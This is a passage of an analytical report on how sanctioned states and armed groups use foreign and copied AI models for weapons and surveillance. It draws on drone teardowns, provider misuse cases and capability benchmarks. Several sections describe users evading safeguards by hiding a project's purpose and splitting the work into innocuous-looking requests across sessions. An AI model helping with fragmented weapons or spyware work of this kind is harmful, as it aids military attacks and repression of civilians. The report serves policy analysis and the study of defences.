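The manager said the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work, and Anthropic could not confirm that some of the orders were linked to the government or the defence industry. One order had supposedly shipped, but Anthropic doesn't establish how much reached Russia. Russian buyers already had working grey-market routes, and the manager asked Claude to explain one of them. Claude probably helped the manager mainly by reducing office work. A good open-weight model could write most of the same letters and spreadsheets, so losing the account may not have set the manager back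 much.

### Foreign parts and software in captured drones

Foreign technology is easier to document in Russian drones because Ukrainian specialists take apart the ones they recover. Bondar's analysis covers 705 components that can support AI, such as processors, memory and sensors. More than half came from US companies, including 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9%. Most of the components were commercial electronics with many civilian uses.

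The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan put processors and memory chips in the top tier of their list of goods they most want to keep from Russia's arms makers. A Western company would therefore have needed a licence to send Russia most of these parts after the 2022 sanctions. But some may have arrived earlier, and a brand's nationality doesn't show who sold the part.

The V2U attack drone has one of the most capable computers, a Jetson Orin, which is a small AI module from the American company Nvidia, mounted on a board from the Chinese company Leetop. Bondar identifies the board as Leetop's A603, but Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* says it is the A203, citing Ukrainian military intelligence. The two accounts may describe different versions of the drone.

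The Nvidia module is the clearest example of a restricted Western product in the V2U. Japan also controls many electronics exports to Russia, but whether its rules covered the drone's Sony parts depends on which parts they were. The motors and batteries are Chinese, and China hasn't joined the sanctions. Ukrainian intelligence described most of the V2U's foreign parts as Chinese. This is consistent with Bondar's low figure for China, which excludes motors, batteries and other parts unrelated to AI.

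The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a vision model that Ultralytics released in 2020 for anyone to download. If so, the best-documented foreign model in a Russian weapon is small and six years old, and export rules on the newest language models would not have kept it out of Russia.

Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used the V2U as a fully autonomous weapon. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no communications equipment, so nobody could have steered them in flight. A drone without a modem could be flying to fixed coordinates, so the onboard computer and reports of V2Us choosing their own targets are better evidence of autonomy.

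Russia's most common AI drones are much simpler. The operator of a Molniya picks a target, and if jamming cuts the signal, the software keeps following a moving shape that stands out from its background, without recognising what the shape is. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancets.

ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, appears to use the same vision software in its military drones as in civilian ones that inspect energy facilities. Russian defence companies can also use Platform-GNS, a domestic toolkit for training vision models, for free. Russia therefore has more of its own software to build on in computer vision than in language models, though much of the hardware that runs it is still American.

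### Help from China, Iran and North Korea

The model weights that Chinese companies publish for anyone to use are China's best-documented contribution to Russian language models. Russia may soon also get Chinese chips to run its models. *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Sber's chief, Herman Gref, discussed buying chips for GigaChat during Putin's visit to China in May 2026. Vedyakhin wouldn't give details of the talks, but he said most existing models depend on Nvidia's CUDA software, which is an obstacle for any new supplier.

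Chinese help with weapons consists mostly of parts. A US Army report by T2COM (2025) lists Chinese civilian technology and components among what has helped Russia build AI-enabled weapons. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* (2026) finds that Russia absorbs such parts easily but has struggled to use Chinese targeting data, because of language, training and incompatible systems. A language model might help translate the data, but Russia would still have to reorganise the units that act on it.

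Russia now builds Iran's Shahed drones itself under the name Geran, and in 2026 it unveiled the Geran-4, which reportedly uses machine vision to find and strike targets on its own, according to Frontliner's *Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. T2COM also credits Iran with supplying AI-enhanced drones, and says Iran and North Korea are both studying how Russia and Ukraine use AI in the war. No public evidence shows that either country has worked with Russia on adapting a language model.

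## What have Iran, the Houthi authorities and North Korea done?

Outsiders can see some of Russia's use of foreign models because Russian companies publish what they build. Iran, the Houthis and North Korea reveal much less. Most of what outsiders know about language models in Iranian and Yemeni military work comes from American providers that caught users breaking their rules, so it concerns those providers' closed models. There is little evidence that any of the three has adapted an open-weight model for weapons.

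### Iran's plans and claims

In 2021 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, issued a directive that led to a national AI strategy. The aims were to expand domestic research, depend less on foreigners and make Iran a regional technological power, according to *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. Parliament approved a National Artificial Intelligence Document in June 2024. The researcher Avi Davidi writes that the army's ground forces now refuse to buy equipment that isn't "smart".

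Sanctions and isolation have held these plans back. In an earlier study, Recorded Future noted that Iran lacks a flourishing private AI industry and expected its government to lead development and seek help from China and Russia. Some of that help comes through universities. RFE/RL's *From Russia With Expertise* found that Iranians studying in Russia often work on projects with military applications, and that some join bodies linked to Iran's armed forces after returning home.

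Military journals suggest what Iranian officers and engineers want from AI. The Financial Times' *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT* examined about 300 articles from the past five years, including studies on using AI in electronic warfare, command centres, drone guidance and underwater targeting. The newspaper doesn't say how many of the 300 were about AI. Like the Chinese military papers, the articles show what people are researching rather than what soldiers use.

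Iranian state media claim far more. Press TV's *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026) describes Iran as "rapidly embedding" AI in missile guidance, satellite image processing, drone swarms and air defence.

### What the 2026 war showed

After the war began with American and Israeli air strikes on 28 February 2026, Recorded Future compared Iran's earlier announcements with public reports of the fighting. It found no independent confirmation that Iran had used AI on the battlefield.

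| Weapon | What Iran claimed | What the war showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-161 drone | AI for targeting and coordination | Iran may have used it; nobody has confirmed the AI |
| Arash-2 drone | AI navigation that resists jamming | Iran says it hit Ben Gurion Airport on 21 March; nobody has confirmed the strike or the AI |
| Abu Mahdi cruise missile and four other munitions | AI-enhanced capabilities | No confirmed use of AI |
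| Drone boats | AI to carry out an attack or spying mission and return | A boat attacked a tanker on 1 March, but a remote operator or a preset course could explain it |

Iranian commanders had promoted AI missiles for years, but their wartime statements emphasised mass salvos and a hypersonic weapon, and mentioned AI only as an enemy asset to attack. Recorded Future points out that an Israeli strike killed Alireza Tangsiri, the naval commander who had made most of the claims about AI missiles. His death can't fully explain the silence about Iran's own AI, because he died on 26 March, almost four weeks into the war.

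No public examination of an Iranian drone shot down between 28 February and 1 June identified AI components. This does not show that the drones had none, because investigators may have kept their findings secret and software is difficult to recognise in wreckage.

The best reason to suspect that Iran used AI drones is its cooperation with Russia. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces brought down an upgraded Shahed launched by Russia and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module and a thermal camera inside, which together allowed the drone to identify a target and steer towards it without GPS. During the 2026 war Russia reportedly sent Iran parts for modified Shaheds, and unconfirmed pictures of debris near Dubai seemed to show a drone from a Russian factory. Iran may therefore have received AI-equipped versions of its own design, but this is unverified. The AI in such a drone would be vision software rather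 than an adapted language model.

AI may also have helped Iran choose targets. Nicole Grajewski, an expert on the Iranian military at Sciences Po in Paris, told the Financial Times that the consistent targeting in Iran's first salvos could be a sign of rudimentary AI. It could equally be a sign of good preparation, since planners could have listed the fixed American bases in the Gulf years earlier. Iran may also have benefited from AI that it didn't run itself, since it would have needed only the finished satellite images. According to an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that Recorded Future cites, the Chinese company MizarVision produced such images, in which AI had helped to tag military sites.

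### What Iranian users did with closed models

The evidence is firmer for Iranian use of American chatbots. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an account, linked to Iran, that used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region. Claude helped write software that gathered public data on ships' positions. The user also collected the names of American personnel from photo captions, and listed known security flaws in types of equipment found on ships. All of this information was public, so Claude probably helped mainly by making the work faster and better organised. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

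The same account was used to develop software for Iranian state systems, including a surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with interception of mobile phone identifiers.

In another case, 16 accounts belonged to two units that Anthropic links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both units supplied a central system called Arman, which holds a file on each person under surveillance, including their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It had Claude build a web interface for Arman and analyse 155,216 tweets, and ended up with a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to build a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users.

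Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it helped with much of the surveillance software. A separate Iranian user was building spyware to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the user broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

Most of this is police and intelligence work. The clearest military use is the naval handbooks, which are about finding targets rather than designing weapons. None of the six cases in the report's section on conventional weapons comes from Iran.

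Iranians have also used other American models. In 2025 the company behind Gemini, Google, found that a state-backed hacking group, APT42, had used the model to study how to jam F-35 fighter jets, the Financial Times reports. This shows that the hackers' interests extended to weapons, but not that they had a working jammer.

Recorded Future concluded in July that AI had made Iranian hacking groups faster without giving them new abilities. One group had used ChatGPT to research the controllers that run industrial machinery. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers have since found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, so Recorded Future's conclusion may already need updating.

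### Is Iran's use of open-weight models the larger part?

All of these users relied on companies that could detect them and close their accounts. In a November 2026 essay for the Washington Institute, Hamdi Malik warns that open-weight models, which Iran can run on its own computers, are a "blind spot" beyond the companies' reach. He sees this as a potential new stage in Iran's AI capabilities.

Malik's evidence is indirect. The essay's summary refers to "a growing body of evidence" that Iran and its proxies use AI, especially open-weight models, but he infers how Iran "may be deploying" those models from incidents that all involve Claude. He also cites Mohammad Reza Naqdi, an adviser to the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a force separate from the regular army. Naqdi said in August that the IRGC had been told to prepare for operations far from Iran, which is evidence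 of hostile intent but not of what software the IRGC uses. None of these examples shows an Iranian military unit using a downloaded model.

The Financial Times reports that Iran has built much of its AI infrastructure on open-source and locally designed models, which run on closed networks. The article doesn't name a model, or a unit or weapon that uses one. Its most concrete example is a national AI platform from Sharif University in Tehran, designed to keep working if Iran disconnects from the global internet. Western governments have sanctioned Sharif for its close military ties, so the armed forces may well have access to the platform, but the article doesn't say that they use it. A provider can't switch off a model that runs locally, but the hardware can still be attacked. In early April 2026, American and Israeli air strikes severely damaged the data centre that housed the platform's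 core equipment.

Leeron Walter of the data-protection company Teramind told Fortune (2026) that Iran can simply download Llama or DeepSeek. Iran also has a motive to do so, because a local model would keep working during internet blackouts like the 88-day one that began on 8 January 2026.

On the other hand, Iranian security units went to the trouble of getting Claude accounts when they could have downloaded capable models for free. They presumably found Claude better or more convenient, at least for writing software. They may still have relied heavily on local models for secret work, which they would have been least willing to send to an American company.

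Anthropic's report has stronger evidence about a case from Mali. A consultant used Claude to design a mass-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, and Anthropic established that the finished system ran local models on the customer's premises. Neither Malik's examples nor the Financial Times article contains anything that specific about Iran's armed forces.

Iran's military probably runs some open-weight models, since they cost little and have obvious advantages. A cybersecurity analyst told the Financial Times that the visible activity is "only the tip of the iceberg". That may be true, but nobody has published a measurement of the hidden activity.

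### The weapons engineers in northern Yemen

The most detailed account of weapons work comes from northern Yemen. The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control most of the area, including the capital, Sanaa. They collect taxes and run ministries, but a rival administration, the internationally recognised government of Yemen, holds other parts of the country. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, considers the burden of governing an impoverished territory the biggest constraint on the Houthis joining Iran's war. But holding territory also helps them militarily, because engineers can work and test rockets there much as they would in a state. Legally, the Houthis are still a movement under a UN arms embargo.

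Anthropic found a cell of engineers in northern Yemen working on three programmes:

- a guided rocket that would home in on its target in the last phase of flight, with a flight computer similar to the electronics in a phone
- a ballistic missile with several stages and a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to Israel
- a family of missiles called R2000, with one version designed to carry a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound

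The engineers used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Together they produced software to steer and stabilise the weapons, and simulations to test it.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The engineers hid the purpose of the software and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole project.

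The guided rocket got as far as a test firing, which apparently failed. Anthropic infers this because the engineers returned within hours to ask Claude to help find out what had gone wrong. The company has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon, and it doesn't report a test of either of the other two designs. It also acknowledges that it could see only part of the programme.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information about the cell with governments and companies. By then the engineers had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software such as MATLAB. The toolkit isn't a copy of Claude, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it contains a language model. The engineers can keep testing designs with it, but to write substantial new software they would need human programmers or another model. An open-weight model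 would be an obvious replacement, though Anthropic doesn't report that they have used one.

The rocket was the only weapon known to have flown, and the hypersonic missile was one of several designs. News coverage made the case sound more advanced than it was. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Iran and Houthi rebels used Anthropic's Claude AI to target US warships* also says that the users "build hypersonic missiles".

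The headline also attributes the work to "Houthi rebels". Anthropic refers only to "northern Yemen" and doesn't say who paid or commanded the engineers. Malik more carefully places them in "Houthi-held territory". The Houthis are the most likely sponsors, because developing long-range missiles and test-firing rockets on their territory would be hard without their consent. Malik discusses the cell as part of the threat from Iran and its proxies, but Anthropic doesn't mention any Iranian role.

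### North Korea

North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, often talks about military AI. In September 2026 he spent three days inspecting munitions factories and called for AI and automation as part of modernising weapons, according to *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* (Reddy, 2026). On 29 October he visited a drone exhibition and demanded "absolute superiority" in drones, according to *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones* (Reddy, 2026). The event included a live demonstration of attack drones, cruise missiles and large rocket launchers, according to *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026).

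The Russian state agency Sputnik, relaying North Korean media, reported that Kim wanted AI built into uncrewed weapons much faster and asked scientists for major results in defence AI. Given these requests, he probably thinks much of the work is still to be done.

North Korean state media claim one finished product, a fast torpedo called the Zam-2.0. They said it was equipped with AI and that the navy had tested it on 15 October. They released no pictures, according to Sokolin's *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo* (2026), so outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against. If the torpedo does use AI, the AI is most likely a small program that picks out a ship from sonar signals, which North Korean engineers could train without a foreign language model.

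The documented use of foreign models is mainly in hacking. According to the Financial Times, Google's research found that both Iranian and North Korean hackers used Gemini, and that the Iranians used it much more. Hackers can help a weapons programme by stealing designs or money to pay for it, but this finding doesn't link Gemini to either kind of theft. None of Anthropic's six weapons cases involves North Korea.

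North Korea could bring in open-weight models on a disk and run the smaller ones despite the export controls on chips. That makes military use of such models possible, and perhaps likely. But there is no public evidence from North Korea comparable to China's tenders or Russia's model cards, and the case that it has adapted a foreign model for weapons work rests almost entirely on its motive and opportunity to do so.

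## How much does a copied model help weapons engineers?

Knowing that an army has a capable model doesn't tell outsiders what the army gains from it. Researchers call that gain uplift, meaning what a user achieves with a model beyond what the same user could achieve without it:

uplift = result with the model − result without it

Anthropic assesses the difference a model makes in terms of speed, scale and depth. With a copied model, a weapons office might finish a design sooner, work on more designs at once, or attempt one that its staff previously lacked the skills for.

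A capability score measures how well a model does a task by itself, not how much it helps an engineer. A company that already has excellent flight software gains little from a model that can write it, but a model that usually fails may still help a great deal if its user can recognise the occasional good answer and had no other way to get one.

### What a measurement of uplift looks like

The best example comes from hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading closed models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and all attempted the same challenges. Most differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all participants failed the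 harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical training. The novices gained most on the opening questions, where the model helped them get started.

If weapons engineering follows the same pattern, trained engineers will gain less than beginners. But refusals slowed down half of the participants with AI, and an army that holds a model's weights can remove many of those refusals. The models in the trial were also at least a year older than today's. No comparable trial of weapons engineers appears to be public, so the debate relies mostly on capability scores.

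### Anthropic's drone simulations

The most relevant scores are in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). Each model was given a written brief, basic programming tools and a small simulated drone. Without human help, it wrote flight software, launched the drone, received the kind of data an engineer would get from a test flight, and revised the software before launching again. The simulator varied each launch so that a model couldn't memorise one situation.

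One task was to steer the drone into a vehicle that the simulator had marked in the first camera image. Each model had 12 launches per trial and five trials in each of nine settings, or 540 launches. Another task was to find a target and drop three payloads on it. The last task was to reach a destination while satellite navigation failed or gave false positions.

Anthropic ran the tests on its own closed models and on the open-weight Kimi K3. K3 is a fair example of what a state under sanctions could download, though it is disputed whether K3 learned from Claude.

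| Measure | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on a parked, easily visible vehicle | 15% | 5% | 53% | 70% | 80% |
| Hits on a vehicle at road speed | 1.6% | 0% | 17% | 20% | 47% |
| Hits across all nine settings | 1.6% | 0.7% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| Flights with a median drop within 5 m of a still target | 83% | 92% | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all |
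| The same, for a slowly moving target | 53% | Under half | 69% | 77% | 76% |
| The same, for a weaving target in gusty wind | Almost none | Almost none | 7% | 4% | 28% |

Nearly all of K3's hits came in the easiest setting, a parked vehicle. It hit the vehicle in 15% of 60 launches, or nine times, and its overall hit rate of 1.6% across 540 launches also works out to about nine hits. Sonnet 5, the weakest Claude model in the test, hit the parked vehicle three times. With only five trials each, that difference could be luck. Opus 5's 48 hits are much harder to attribute to luck. No model consistently handled camouflaged vehicles, evading vehicles or decoys.

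The hit rate also counts every launch, including the early failures, whereas a weapons engineer would keep only the best version of the software and copy it onto every drone. An army would care a great deal whether a 15% average came from one trial that ended with a working program or from scattered lucky hits in all five trials.

K3 came much closer to the Claude models at dropping payloads. Against a still target, its median miss was 0.4 metres, slightly better than Sonnet 5's.

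K3 did worst when something interfered with satellite navigation. It flew the route competently with a clean signal, but in all four settings with interference it ended well over 100 metres from its destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically finished 15 to 20 metres away and got about a third of its flights within five metres. All the models did poorly when the interference gave them false positions that drifted slowly. Jamming is routine in Ukraine, so this is probably K3's most important weakness for military use.

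### Finding people and places

Anthropic also tested skills that help intelligence analysts more than engineers. Models had to work out where 6,000 social media photographs, including outdoor ones, were taken, using only the image and what they had learned in training. K3's median error was 385 kilometres, against 37 for the best model, Mythos Preview. That is too inaccurate for aiming a weapon. K3 did place about 1,000 of the photographs within one kilometre, but an analyst would need a way to tell those from the rest.

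For a human comparison, Anthropic used results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level images. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 kilometres, compared with 1,714 kilometres for players in a lower division. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could look around in them.

K3 came closer to the best models when working with text. It estimated where 1,697 people lived from a week of each person's old Twitter posts, with a median error of 26 kilometres, compared with 20 for Mythos Preview. It also did about as well as the best models at linking accounts that belonged to the same invented person, except in the hardest cases.

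The speed figures are better evidence of uplift than the accuracy scores. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a typical 37,000-word collection of posts, which Anthropic estimated a person would need about two and a half hours just to read. But Anthropic did not have analysts do the task, so the speed gain wasn't measured either.

### From a simulation to a working drone

The simulated images were far simpler than real ones, which made it easier to write software that recognised the target. The task was harder in other ways, because real drones can carry better cameras than the simulated one, or infrared cameras, and some use a ready-made module to track a target. Anthropic acknowledges that nothing substitutes for tests on real hardware.

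It nevertheless calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had no internet, no library of finished solutions and no human to help them read the flight data. Anthropic thinks that a human partner could have corrected most of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. This is a good argument about the simulated tasks, but a real weapon might do worse, because heat, vibration and faulty parts could cause software that worked in the simulator to fail.

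Anthropic's *Project Pilot* shows how much one missing skill can matter on a real drone. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, split the job of finding and following a person in an office into five parts and ran 15 closed models through simulations of each. Claude Fable 5's best runs matched or beat a reference solution, built by people working with AI, on four of the five parts, but its average results did so on only three. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference software did, but it couldn't build an accurate map of the rooms and flew into a wall it mistook for a doorway. Andon Labs found that models' average results trailed their best ones by about six months. That gap matters less to an engineer, who can choose the best run, than to a soldier, who has to rely on average performance.

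The K3 scores are also out of date. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. Mythos 5 hit the parked vehicle on 53% of launches in Anthropic's simulation. Nobody has published a test of K3.1 Pro on flight software, but if it has improved as much at that as at hacking, most of the gap in the easiest setting has already closed.

Copying could leave a model weaker in some subjects than its general scores suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as an explanation for K3's poor hacking results, since Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests and few answers to them would have reached a copy's training data. The explanation fits weapons engineering less well, because Anthropic introduced its new weapons filters only recently and much flight software is ordinary robotics, which a provider has little reason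 to block.

### Can an army rely on the answers?

A model's reliability matters less in engineering than in planning, because an engineer can test the model's code in a simulator before trusting it, while a commander may not find a mistake in its plan until the operation has begun.

The smallest models, which a soldier could run on a laptop, perform worst. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models of different sizes on 136 tactical problems from real conflicts since 1945. It scored the quality of each decision from 0 to 1 and counted how often the decisions complied with the laws of war when those laws limited the options.

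| Model | Decision quality in cities | Lawful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 0.80 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (large, open-weight) | 0.64 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small, open-weight) | 0.13 | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small, open-weight) | 0.11 | 31% |

Compression made the small models worse. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits per parameter cut its share of lawful decisions from 31% to 7.5%. The small models usually took 17 to 31 seconds to answer on a gaming laptop, so they rarely met the researchers' five-second limit for urgent decisions.

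These results don't rule out every model that an army could run in the field. Li and colleagues skipped the range between about 20 and 70 billion parameters, and they didn't fine-tune any model on military material. EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter model still scored highly on questions about doctrine after compression to 4 bits, though those questions were probably easier. In *WARBENCH*, three language models scored the answers using checklists from military lawyers. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, may have favoured their own answers.

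Larger models can be inconsistent too. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, asking each question five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The share of answers selecting a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Some disagreement was expected because the researchers shuffled the options and used random sampling, as chatbots normally do. There were also no correct answers to compare with. Even so, a model isn't much use for advice on nuclear force if its recommendation changes when the question is repeated.

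The newest test, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), covers target recognition rather than planning. It asked models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians.

American experiments with planning tools have gone better, though not consistently. In a 2025 US Air Force test called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for an air attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), some of the AI plans would not have worked, and their errors were subtle, such as ignoring how weather would affect a sensor. The U.S. Department of War reported more favourably that the software was as accurate as people and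 that a single correction raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

Henley reported for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the next test, DASH-3, the best tool's plans were sound 97% of the time and the human planners' 48%. The comparison favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their training, and that the winning company had reworked all the briefing data so that its tool could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up options is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process.

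Those companies built their tools for the task and had clean data. A Chinese or Iranian unit that connects a general model to its own messy files will probably get worse results, at least until it does the same preparation.

### The case for a large effect

Writing flight software takes scarce and expensive expertise, and sanctions make it harder to hire foreign specialists or buy foreign engineering tools. A model can do part of that work very cheaply. The engineers in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human programmers, and a small Russian team got as far as loading drone-swarm software onto real circuit boards.

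Anthropic found that people in the weapons cases it investigated already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware. So Claude didn't create their programmes, but experienced people thought its help was worth the risk of getting caught.

One user probably worked for a large and well-staffed arms industry. Anthropic linked the user to a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell the navy an anti-torpedo system. Claude drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, acted as a hostile expert reviewer after each draft, and helped write parts of the control software. This mostly saved time, much of it on paperwork. Arms programmes produce a lot of paperwork, so even a country with plenty of engineers benefits from freeing them for other work.

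States can also do more with the same software than a small group can. A terrorist cell with good guidance code still has to find parts and somewhere to test them. Iran and North Korea have missile factories and test ranges, and Russia has years of combat footage for training vision software. Anthropic argues that models could amplify the power of states that are short of analysts or engineers.

Hands-on experience may also be less of an obstacle than people assume. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on the barrier of tacit knowledge, the hard-to-explain know-how people gain by doing a job. They think language models can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. Their paper is about biological weapons, and its argument applies better to a missile engineer's know-how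 than to the missile's metal and fuel.

### The case for a small effect

Software is only one part of a weapon, so writing it faster may not speed up the whole programme much. The effect depends on how much of the development time software takes, as two examples with invented shares show. Suppose software takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a missile, and a model lets engineers finish it five times as fast. If the stages follow one another, the programme still takes 84% as long as before, and it would take 80% as long even if the software were instant. For a cheap drone made from bought parts, software might take three-fifths of the time, and the same model would cut the total to 52%.

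A language model can't easily shorten testing. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a RAND estimate that testing and evaluation account for 15% of the cost of developing a guided weapon. The Fire Scout, an American uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019. Ukraine has cut approval times for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, because its troops can stop using a cheap drone that fails. Another state at war can shorten approval in the same way, and software then accounts for a larger share of the delay.

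Production matters even more once a design works. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler, and a language model doesn't make motors or batteries. China's share of the permanent magnets in drone motors is 90% to 98%, according to a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. This seriously limits Western manufacturers, but has less effect on China itself or on Russia, which buys Chinese motors. Iran, the Houthis and North Korea depend on what they can make, buy or smuggle.

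The most common objection is that much of the software was already free. The Yemeni engineers started with an open-source autopilot, and the vision model reported in Russia's V2U drone has been available since 2020. A Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300. Steckler cites a finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That gain comes from small programs on board the drone, so an army can get it without a language model.

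In Anthropic's simulations, the models had to write from scratch much of the software that an engineer could download, so a high score exaggerates the uplift for anyone who knows where to look. But someone still has to make the free software work on a particular aircraft, and the engineers in Yemen used Claude for that part of the job.

An organisation's habits may matter as much as its tools. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that shortages have pushed America's adversaries to make choices that produce deadlier weapons than well-funded Western procurement does. If that is right, Russia's success with cheap drones owes more to how it buys and tests them than to any AI model.

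### Which programmes stand to gain most

The arguments that a copied model helps only a little are strongest for ballistic missiles, where engines, materials and flight tests take years, and for countries with many engineers. There is a better case for a large effect in building cheap drones and sorting through intelligence, where much of the work is software and mistakes have minor consequences. Among the states under sanctions, Iran and North Korea probably have the most to gain relative to what they have now, because they can manufacture weapons but have fewer software engineers than China. The same may be true of the Houthis, on a smaller scale. China could gain more in total, since it could spread a modest improvement over a far larger arms industry.

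The uplift from copying is the difference between a copied model and the best alternative available without it. Without unauthorised distillation, these states would still have had older open-weight models, American ones such as Ergo, and whatever the Chinese laboratories could have built by themselves. Models near the bottom of Anthropic's table, such as K3 and Sonnet 5, can do little against a moving vehicle, so a few months' progress at the right moment could matter. But the advantage lasts only until the state would have got a similar model anyway, perhaps six months later.

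## Can anyone detect military use of a model?

Estimating how much a model helps an army requires knowing how the army uses it. Outsiders can rarely observe this use directly, but several groups can each see part of it.

| Observer | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a closed model | Requests, replies, account details, apparent location | Work on other models or offline |
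| Site that hosts published weights | The account or internet address behind a download | Everything after the download |
| Researchers who read papers and tenders | What units study and ask to buy | Secret projects, and whether anyone uses the results |
| Specialists who take apart captured weapons | Chips and software on board | Models that engineers used during design |
| Intelligence agencies | Possibly any of these, and closed networks too | Hard to say, because they publish little |

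Anthropic points out that governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to piece together what weapons programmes were doing from recovered hardware and public sources. A model provider can see the work while the engineers are still designing.

### What the logs of a closed model show

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three weapons cases from China. In one, a defence researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on an enemy's air defences. The software had about 16 modules, which estimated radar coverage and the effectiveness of jamming, and ranked targets. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases. Account data and flagged content linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Science.

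Another user, who claimed to edit an internal defence publication and lead a team of three, asked Claude about directed-energy weapons over dozens of sessions. The user was mainly interested in high-power microwaves, which can disable drones. The user tried to identify the supplier of a key component and had Claude draft briefings for senior Party, military or security officials. One report for leaders was 23 pages long.

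The third user, who was behind the anti-torpedo proposal, claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. That seemed false, because the logs showed that the user wanted a Chinese-language specification that would win approval from a Chinese defence company. Anthropic couldn't establish which company was involved, and providers often find it harder to identify a user from logs than to tell what the user is building.

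### Why single requests look harmless

Many of the requests people make when developing weapons resemble ordinary civilian ones. Students ask for help with the basic physics of radar, which is in textbooks. Office workers ask chatbots to criticise draft proposals, and journalists summarise public reports about microwave weapons. Anthropic describes the Moscow procurement manager's requests as "individually mundane", as were many requests in the Chinese cases. The people developing weapons also spread their work over many sessions to hide its purpose.

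A filter that checks each request separately will therefore miss some projects. The provider has to connect sessions and accounts, which takes time. The air-defence software, for example, had gone through 12 versions before the ban.

Even a complete project can be ambiguous. A Taiwanese analyst who wanted to protect the island's air defences might simulate attacks on the same 12 targets. In the Chinese cases, the users' location was itself a violation, because Anthropic doesn't serve China. It banned the anti-torpedo user for both location and weapons work. If a user worked through a front company in a permitted country, Anthropic would have only the content to judge by.

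### What a ban achieves

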